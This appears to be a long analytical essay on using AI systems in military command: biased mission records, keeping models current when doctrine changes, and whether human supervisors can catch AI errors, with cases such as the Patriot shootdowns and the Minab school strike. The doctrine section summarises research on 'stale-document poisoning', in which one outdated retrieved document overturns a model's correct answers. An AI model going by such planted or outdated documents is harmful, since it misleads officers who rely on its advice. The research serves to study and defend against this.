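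A system trained on the record learns that high-risk missions fail 4% of the time. That is correct for missions this commander would allow, but the system can't tell from the forms which ones those are. If a headquarters dropped the commander's review and flew all of the next 200 high-risk missions, it would expect eight failures and get about 30. With two failures in 50, the 95% range for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, which excludes the true rate without the review, 15%. Collecting more records of the same kind would make matters worse by narrowing the range around 4%.

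The commander was good at choosing which high-risk missions to cancel. Two of the fifty he allowed failed, whereas fifty picked at random would have produced seven or eight failures. But his skill appears in the data only as a low failure rate for high-risk missions. If he rarely cancels medium-risk missions and 5% of those fail, the system will learn to treat "high" as safer than "medium".

Controls can cause a similar mistake. In the 1990s, researchers who trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die. Similarly, if every convoy on a dangerous road had an escort, a system may learn that the road is safe.

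### Recovering the missing outcomes

The obvious remedy is to record the reasons. Suppose the commander was mostly worried about tired crews, and somebody had noted on all 200 forms whether the crew was tired. There were 150 missions with tired crews, of which ten flew and two failed. Another 50 had rested crews, of which 40 flew and none failed. An analyst can now weight each group by its true size:

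(150 × 20% + 50 × 0%) / 200 = 15%

This recovers the right answer, but the estimate depends on only ten flights. One more failure among them would have raised it to 22.5%. If the commander had grounded every tired crew, there would have been no flights to weight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

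Somebody also has to record why missions went ahead, not only why others were cancelled, and the commander has to know the reason. Interviews can bring out some of these reasons, and automatic logs would help too. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, proposes logging an autonomous system's inputs, actions and outcomes for later analysis. A similar log of a commander's decisions could show that a crew had flown twice that day, but not that the pilot had seemed distracted at the briefing.

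De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement between experts where results are missing. If several officers would independently cancel a certain kind of mission, a developer can use their agreement in place of the missing result. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations based on a child maltreatment hotline, where an outcome is known only if staff screen the call in. Combining expert agreement with the known outcomes gave the best results except when the experts shared a bias. Officers who took the same courses may well share one. The method also requires strong agreement, which the airline study suggests officers often wouldn't reach. Treating every cancellation as a failure would be far too crude, since in the example it gives 152 failures in 200, or 76%.

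Engineers could instead simulate the 150 cancelled missions. But they would build the simulations from the forms, which don't include the reasons for cancelling. If the simulated crews are all well rested, most of the missions will go fine.

Comparing commanders who differ in caution avoids that difficulty, because the evidence comes from real flights. Suppose a bolder commander receives 200 similar missions and flies 120 of them, and ten fail. Based on the cautious commander's record alone, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the cancelled missions would have failed, to 76%, if all of them would have. The bolder commander's record narrows this range to between 5% and 45%. If the bolder commander also flies everything the cautious one would, then eight of the 70 additional missions failed, or 11%, which shows that the cautious commander was cancelling the more dangerous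 missions. Neither record shows how many of the 80 missions that both would cancel would have failed.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out in general what such comparisons can and can't reveal. It treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that the choice affects how a case turns out only by affecting whether it goes ahead. This is plausible for loan officers, who have little to do with whether a borrower repays. It is much less plausible for commanders, who often run the missions they approve, and a bold commander may run a mission differently from a cautious one. Armies also don't assign missions at random, and may give the hardest to the commander they trust most.

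A bank could get the missing data by deliberately making a few doubtful loans. A commander can try something similar in an exercise, but it would be wrong to send a tired crew into combat for that purpose.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

Even if the remedies work and the system correctly predicts a 15% chance of failure, someone still has to decide whether to fly. The Army keeps this decision separate from the assessment. A commander weighs the residual risk against the expected benefit, within a tolerance that the responsible commander has set, and may accept a high risk if the benefit is large enough.

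Let V be what success would gain and C what failure would cost, both compared with staying on the ground and measured in the same units. Flying is worthwhile if the chance of failure p satisfies

p < V / (V + C)

Two helicopter missions with the same 15% risk may well have the same rating, even when only one of them should go ahead. If the mission is to deliver supplies that could wait until tomorrow, failure might do 20 times as much harm as success would do good. The highest acceptable risk is then 1/21, or about 5%, so the helicopter should stay where it is. If the mission is to collect wounded soldiers who will otherwise die, failure might do only twice as much harm as success would do good. The limit is then a third, so the helicopter should go.

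The form has no box for V or C, so a system trained on past approvals would learn only which kinds of form commanders tend to sign. It could still warn a commander that a mission looks riskier than anything the command has accepted before. With better records, an engineer might also estimate how past commanders weighed losses against gains. But those commanders worked within the risk tolerance of a particular campaign, which a government may tighten before an election or loosen when a city is about to fall. The results of past missions also don't show whether commanders were right to accept the risk. The rescue may have been worth attempting even if it fails, and ten supply flights that succeeded by luck don't show that an eleventh is worth the risk.

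Stumborg and colleagues compiled 565 questions for people to consider before handing decisions to an autonomous system, including some about whether its military advantage justifies the added risk. A commander can use the list to avoid overlooking something, but still has to make the value judgements and is accountable for the loss if the mission fails.

Commanders can also become more or less willing to accept risk without deciding to. The Army warns that soldiers grow complacent and neglect controls after a long period without incidents. A system trained on approvals from the last quiet months of a deployment would learn that complacency as if it were the command's considered judgement about acceptable risk.

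## What happens when doctrine changes

A commander can change a force's tolerance for risk with a single order, but doctrine takes much longer to change. By the time a new manual appears, units in the field have often already changed how they operate. It is then hard to ensure that a system trained on the old manual follows the new one.

### How armies revise doctrine

Revising a manual mostly means getting people to agree. In the US Army, writers at the school or centre responsible for a subject collect lessons from exercises and operations, write a draft and send it round the force for comment. They deal with the comments, often circulate another draft, and then need a senior officer's approval. This commonly takes more than a year. The Army published new editions of FM 3-0, its main manual on operations, in 2017, 2022 and 2025. When a manual changes, schools have to rewrite their lessons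 and tests, so a student may still be learning the old version months later.

The delay is reasonable because a manual has to suit units in very different places, and a technique that worked for one battalion for a month may have succeeded by luck. Between editions, armies circulate lessons-learned bulletins and local standing orders, which are quicker to write but carry less authority. A headquarters' document store will probably contain all of these, and some will contradict others.

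In the war in Ukraine, battlefield practice has changed much faster than written doctrine. The US Army published a manual on countering drones in 2017 and replaced it in August 2023. By then, both sides in Ukraine were attacking vehicles with small drones that a pilot steers by video, and a common defence was to jam the radio link. In 2024, Russian units began using drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam. Ukrainian units adopted them too, and both sides hung nets over supply roads. Advice to rely on jamming was sensible in the summer of 2023 but useless against these drones about a year later. Soldiers learned this from neighbouring units and from videos long before it could have appeared in a manual.

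Some changes took only weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and 6% effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The rule in SALUTE's artillery question was still correct in Ukraine, but it applied only when satellite positioning worked, and that could change quickly.

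### Retraining the model

The obvious way to update a model for a new manual is to train it on the manual, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities. SALUTE's developers also had to guard against this. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies forgetting as the main risk of continued pretraining.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts, one after another, and tested how well it remembered the earlier ones. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a plain statement of it, the model answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with what people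 normally believe, it answered 46% correctly.

In a further experiment, whether the model retained the original fact depended on how later facts were taught, while the way the original was taught made no clear difference. An army could therefore teach a model one change in doctrine carefully and still lose it by teaching the next ten badly. Models taught by repetition could also often recite a fact without being able to use it, for instance to work out that a Zorvathine flask would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

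These were small models learning facts one at a time, whereas developers usually train on many changes together and mix in older material, as SALUTE's did. Other results are more encouraging. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers trained eight models further on clinical text and then merged them with the originals. All eight matched or beat the originals' average on general tests. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) describes a method that cut the worst loss in one test from 42 points to 7. Forgetting looks manageable if engineers check for it every time they retrain a model.

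Removing the old belief may be harder. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. Asked an open question, the models gave the new answer. Asked whether the old answer was correct, they still tended to answer yes, and they also answered yes when asked about the new one. The training text had never ruled out the old answer. New manuals often state the new rule without mentioning the old one, and a busy officer is quite likely to seek confirmation of the old rule by asking, "It's still fifty metres, isn't it?"

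Sometimes a model has learned the new fact but still answers with the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four models on who currently holds various offices. Where a model could produce the current name when prompted, it still gave the outdated one in 4% to 10% of cases. Adding a date to the question ("As of 2024, who was...") recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases, so software that adds the date to every question would be a simple partial remedy.

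### Editing a single fact

A quicker method changes only the parameters that seem to hold one fact. Engineers treat a layer of the network as a table of associations, in which a matrix W turns an internal pattern k, representing a subject, into a pattern v, representing what the model associates with it. They then look for a new matrix W′ such that

W′k = v(new), while W′kᵢ ≈ Wkᵢ for a sample of other subjects kᵢ

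The second condition protects unrelated knowledge, but it can also protect outdated knowledge. Suppose engineers lower a bridge's load limit from 70 tonnes to 40. An edited model might give the new limit and still recommend the bridge for a 60-tonne tank, because it learned separately that tanks use that route.

The limited evidence on such consequences is not reassuring. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two models scored only 0.33 and 0.50 on the logical consequences of successful edits, though the comparisons covered just nine and eight facts. However, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% improvement over the best earlier method on multi-step questions.

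Editing can also damage a model's knowledge of history. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), edited models scored at most 0.303 when asked what had been true in an earlier period, compared with 0.954 for a model trained on both old and new facts. An army can't simply erase its old rules, because anyone investigating a shooting needs to know which rules applied that day.

### Looking up the current manual

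When a system retrieves doctrine from stored documents, updating the doctrine only requires replacing a file. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

The models also often followed outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or platform policy had changed. They picked questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then showed it one outdated document. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A headquarters would probably include such an instruction, as Dantas did for the Brazilian pilots' assistant, because it wants answers from doctrine rather than from the model's memory. Stronger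 models can be misled too, since one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

A model given the current document can still answer wrongly if it also sees the outdated one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. Two Qwen models answered every question correctly when the statements were the current fact and three irrelevant ones. When the researchers swapped one irrelevant statement for the outdated fact, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 44.6% and the larger one's to 87.8%. Many of the outdated facts matched what the models had learned in pretraining. The same would be true of old doctrine, which has been on public websites for years.

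Even a correction can mislead a weak model. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user said that "visual" was an earlier choice and no longer current. When asked for the current choice, a small Qwen model answered "visual", while GPT-4o answered correctly. Armies issue change notices that also quote the old wording.

Dating documents does not reliably stop models from relying on outdated guidance. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 the date of every passage and told them to prefer the newest, but outdated passages still cut accuracy by at least 20%. In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance in an old document was sometimes in force and sometimes not. Models mostly failed to adjust. Once the researchers told the models when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched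 correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less, which is a problem for devices that have to work without a network.

### Forty documents against one

In a hypothetical case, an army has always told brigades to set up their headquarters on one site, where the staff can talk face to face. Under a new manual, they must split the headquarters across several small sites if the enemy has surveillance drones. Only the new manual contains this rule, while forty documents still contain the old one: the previous manual and the course notes, checklists and exercise instructions based on it.

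Suppose a developer retrains a model on all 41, and nothing else in the text helps the model tell them apart. If q is the probability that the model gives to the new rule, the training loss is

−40 log(1 − q) − log q

which is lowest at q = 1/41, or about 2.4%. Real documents have titles and dates, so the result would probably be less extreme, but experiments support the direction. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) identifies a fact's frequency in the training text as a key determinant of recall. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers varied how often models saw competing associations, and the models' preferences shifted towards the more frequent one in all nine runs. The developer could even the odds by including the new manual forty times, but O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that forty different examples of the new rule would work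 much better.

With retrieval, the software might pick the five passages most similar to an officer's question. If all 41 passages are about equally similar, the new manual has about a 12% chance (5/41) of being picked. Showing the model twenty passages raises this to 49%, but even if the new manual is included, the other nineteen will contain the old rule.

Models tend to give the answer that most of their documents support. In Naphade's *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), four models did so about 70% of the time on contested questions. Paraphrases of one document changed their answers more often than distinct documents did, and most of the forty documents more or less paraphrase the old manual. A source's authority offers little protection against repetition. In Schuster, Gautam and Markert's *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 13 models generally followed a government source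 over a social media user, but switched when the social media claim appeared twice. When the researchers merged the two agreeing sources into one entry, the models mostly returned to the government's claim. Merging the forty documents should likewise help, if the software can detect that a checklist and a lecture make the same point.

The army could instead filter by date and give the model only documents at least as recent as the new manual. This works if every later document is correct. But if the staff college has since reprinted six sets of course notes without revising them, they pass the filter, and the model receives the old rule six times and the new one once. Ahmed and colleagues tested a milder version that ranked newer documents higher. It reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make it favour outdated documents.

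A strict filter also removes the parts of the old manual that are still correct. When the brigade helps after a flood, with no enemy present, it should still set up on one site. The new manual gives only the rule for facing drones, and the filter has removed the old manual, which gave the rule for other situations.

A better approach is to keep the old passages and label them, for example, "Replaced on 1 March for brigades facing surveillance drones; otherwise still in force."

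| Method | Facing enemy drones (should split up) | Flood relief (should use one site) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all 41 documents | Probably wrong | Right |
| Retrieving five passages | Usually wrong | Right |
| Retrieval filtered by date | Right, unless reprints get through | May be wrong |
| Retrieval with labelled passages | Probably right, with a large model | Probably right, with a large model |

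Someone has to write the labels, which means deciding how widely the new rule applies and which old exceptions still apply. That takes an experienced officer's judgement every time doctrine changes. The system also needs current information on whether there are drones overhead, which no document can provide.

### Testing again after each change

An update meant to change one rule can change other behaviour, so test results for the old version are weak evidence about the new one. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), researchers trained an older Llama model on a series of specialist subjects, and its safety score fell by 47.8 points, though nobody had tried to make it less safe. A special training method preserved 93% of the original score.

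The risk from each update also adds up. Suppose each update has a 2% chance, an invented figure, of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices. With weekly updates, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. Monthly updates would lower that chance to about 22%, but leave the system out of date for longer.

When doctrine changes, some answers in the test's answer key also become wrong, and a correctly updated system will lose marks on those questions. Testers therefore need new questions whose answers should have changed, and old questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

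The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon is now revising, requires further testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. An autonomous weapon that needed senior officials' approval must go back to them if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. These requirements are in tension, because fast reprogramming is of limited use if the testing takes months.

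Replacing a file in a document store changes what a system does without altering its code. The directive partly covers this, because it requires monitoring for changes in data inputs that could contribute to failures. But it applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a planning assistant in a headquarters, even if the assistant's advice leads to a strike.

### Updating people and updating software

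People who favour these systems can point out that human officers are harder to update. An officer who has set up a single large headquarters on every exercise for fifteen years may agree with the new manual and still pitch the tents close together when tired. An army has to retrain such people one by one, while it can replace the software on every connected unit overnight.

Fast software updates are an advantage, especially for narrow, clearly bounded changes such as a new radio frequency or a lower load limit for a bridge. If the enemy finds a way round a jammer on Monday, a force that can update its software by Wednesday may save many lives.

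An update that reaches every unit at once also spreads any error in the new rule or in the limits given by a label. When people change slowly, some brigades are still doing things the old way, and a commander can compare the results. An army can get some of this benefit by updating a few units first, but neighbouring units will then follow different rules for a while. Units whose devices are cut off from the network will be out of step with their neighbours anyway.

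### A command without a manual

Much of the guidance for autonomous warfare is still unwritten. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and the team setting it up issued a one-page list of deadlines on 30 November. According to Vincent, the team was to tell the services which robotics career fields to create by 4 December, discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to start work about ten months after the services receive the robotics direction. Vincent lists no deadline for doctrine.

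The US Army is setting up its own command for unmanned and autonomous warfare. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that a memo of 1 October ordered the Army's vice chief of staff to establish it. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, writes that officer courses on planning large operations are not yet systematically designed to teach the use of AI, and proposes simulated planning exercises with compulsory time for reflection.

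The directive requires each autonomous weapon to have its own doctrine and training, which the services must review periodically. The doctrine's writers will have few experienced users to consult, so they will probably have to revise the first editions quickly. Each edition will also be stored with manuals for crewed units, which may well outnumber it by more than forty to one.

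## Can human supervisors supply the judgement a system lacks?

Armed forces usually answer doubts about a system's judgement by promising that a person will check its output. An officer might notice that a plan follows an outdated manual, or that a risk rating doesn't account for a tired crew. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made this promise about the AI tools his forces used against Iran in 2026. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that the tools can turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds. The slower process gave people more time to notice mistakes.

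### What a supervisor needs

Suppose software at the lieutenant's checkpoint had recommended firing the flare at the white saloon, and she had to decide whether to approve it. She would need time to think before the car arrived. She would also need information that didn't come from the software, such as the sight of the tea seller still pouring tea, because a screen showing only the car's speed would give her no reason to disagree. She would have to know the town well enough to understand what the tea seller's calm meant. Finally, she would need the authority to refuse, and some confidence that her commander wouldn't punish her for overruling a system that is usually right.

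A supervisor with all of this will still reject some good recommendations. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the supervisor catches, and f the share of good recommendations that the supervisor rejects by mistake. The error rate after supervision is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a hypothetical system recommends 1,000 strikes and 2% of the recommendations are wrong. A supervisor who catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones prevents 10 mistakes and adds 49, raising the number of mistakes from 20 to 59. But a wrongly cancelled strike may only cause a delay, whereas a wrongly approved one may kill a family. If a wrong approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrong cancellation, the supervisor does more good than harm.

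Experiments in other fields also suggest that adding a person doesn't always help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people. Comparing them with the better of the two is a demanding test, and the combinations did beat people working without AI. The results suggest that supervisors add most where they know something the system doesn't, as the lieutenant did.

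### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

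People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from an AI. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these figures combine changes after good and bad advice, so they measure how willing people were to follow an AI, not how often following it led to a mistake.

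Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had been to university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time and the comparison group 18%. The estimates adjust for practice scores and background in AI. But the two surveys were three years apart, and the experiment can't show whether West Point's training made the difference.

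Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. Taken at face value, it would mean that distrust was a much bigger problem than overtrust. But the researchers seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was right and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. They count 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 trials with AI advice that would be expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

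The same problem would make the 8% and 18% underestimate how often bad advice overturns a right answer. If participants were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), the rates would be roughly 11% and 35%. But 52% is about what guessing would achieve, and changing a guessed answer is hardly a failure of judgement.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat give a much higher figure, writing that people in high-stakes settings accept 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. They attribute this to "empirical research" but don't describe the task or the participants alongside the figure, so it can't be used as a general rate. Some experiments do produce results that high. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms while showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

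| Participants | When they saw the advice | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | After answering | 8% switched to the wrong answer |
| Young members of the public | After answering | 18% switched to the wrong answer |
| Very experienced radiologists | Before answering | 55% of answers were wrong |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Before answering | 75% of answers were wrong |
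| Inexperienced radiologists | Before answering | 80% of answers were wrong |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the radiologists had more categories to choose from and got about 20% wrong even with correct suggestions. But experience clearly helped, and it may also have mattered that the cadets had committed to an answer before they saw any advice.

The cadets' results may also be too optimistic because half of the advice in their experiment was wrong, whereas a system in service might be right 99 times in 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. The medics in DARPA's trial trusted systems more when the systems' priorities matched their own, so a supervisor's values may add to the problem.

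### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a 2004 report by the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry. The battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no response, probably because the equipment had failed.

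The board found that the crew lacked much of what a supervisor needs. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they didn't have the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They were fully trained, but the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they believed a missile was coming towards them.

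On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It described a largely automatic system whose crews were trained to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, nearly a third of the total.

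The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The crew of the *Vincennes* went wrong by disregarding correct readings from its equipment, so telling crews to distrust their equipment would not have been enough.

### The school in Minab

AI's role in the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is much less certain. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the school, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iranian state media, quoted by KEYT, reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) criticises the use of outdated targeting data and cites a New York Times report that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible.

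Senior officials also acknowledged that the AI system Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons in the wider campaign, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But no one has publicly attributed the school strike to an AI error, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

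The more specific claims come from unnamed officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account in an openly partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the findings. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. US databases still listed the compound as a military site, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Maven had cut target preparation from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not.

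Other sources disagree about the warnings. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). In March, sources had told Albergotti that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

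These accounts could both be true if they describe different software, but they call for different remedies. If staff relied on Maven for a check it never made, they needed to know its limits. If they ignored alerts, another alert would have achieved little, and they needed more time or more authority to stop the strike. In either case, the people who approved the strike did not receive, or were not persuaded by, information that would have saved the school.

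Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, said its analysts' work was thorough (The Decoder). In May, Cooper described the investigation as "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An official later told CNN that the investigation needed more time because the failures went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but in September a Pentagon spokesperson still said only that the incident was under investigation.

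On 16 September, the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Their warning was about how such systems work in general and didn't establish what happened at Minab.

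One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026) in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, while the systems don't address whether more strikes will win the war. A supervisor who only confirms that each target is valid won't address that question either. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser answer whether a strike could be lawful and a separate policy adviser answer whether it should happen.

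### Losing the practice

Supervision also depends on the skills that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat expect automation to weaken. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers tend to automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to an operator who now gets less practice. Suppose an officer used to make 200 decisions a year, and a system takes over all but the hardest 5%. She now makes ten a year, so she would need twenty years to get the practice she once got in one. She also sees few of the ordinary cases that teach people what normal looks like.

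Some of the best evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain some of the fall.

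In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. That is a bad sign for military command, where nearly all the skill is mental.

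No comparable public measurement seems to exist for officers who use planning or targeting software. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that standard tests of AI models reveal little about over-reliance, stress or the gradual loss of operators' skills, because they examine the models without the people who use them.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that academies make officers explain their reasoning in writing, appoint people to challenge a commander's thinking, and keep non-digital methods in use as a fallback. These suggestions are sensible, but the pair don't measure whether they work. There is some experimental support for letting people experience a system's failures during training, instead of only warning them about failures. In a small 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, participants trained this way with a diagnostic aid later checked its advice more thoroughly,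 though still not completely.

Armies could also reserve some routine decisions for people, much as airlines have pilots fly by hand on some flights. A staff might plan every fifth exercise without the software and then compare its plan with the software's. This would take extra time and produce some worse plans, so it suits exercises better than operations.

### Designs that help people check

One way to reduce automation bias is to ask supervisors for their judgement before showing them the system's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried the method with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with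 the AI less often, whether or not it was right, so the method did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. It may still be worth using where a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal.

Designers can also show supervisors how uncertain the system is. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that advised them on ice buildup. Pilots who saw a continuously updated estimate of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working. But when Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI's confidence in a 2020 prediction task, their trust better matched the AI's reliability, yet the people and the AI together were no more accurate. Confidence scores would probably not have helped at Minab if the system had treated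 an old database entry as reliable.

Another approach is to plant known errors among the real recommendations and see whether supervisors catch them. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, because people overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for objects in images missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. No public study seems to have measured this with military recommendations. The system would also need a reliable way to block planted errors, so that a supervisor who missed one could not set off a real attack.

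None of these methods supplies independent information. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged a school with a visible playground, because the map would not have contained the military database's error.

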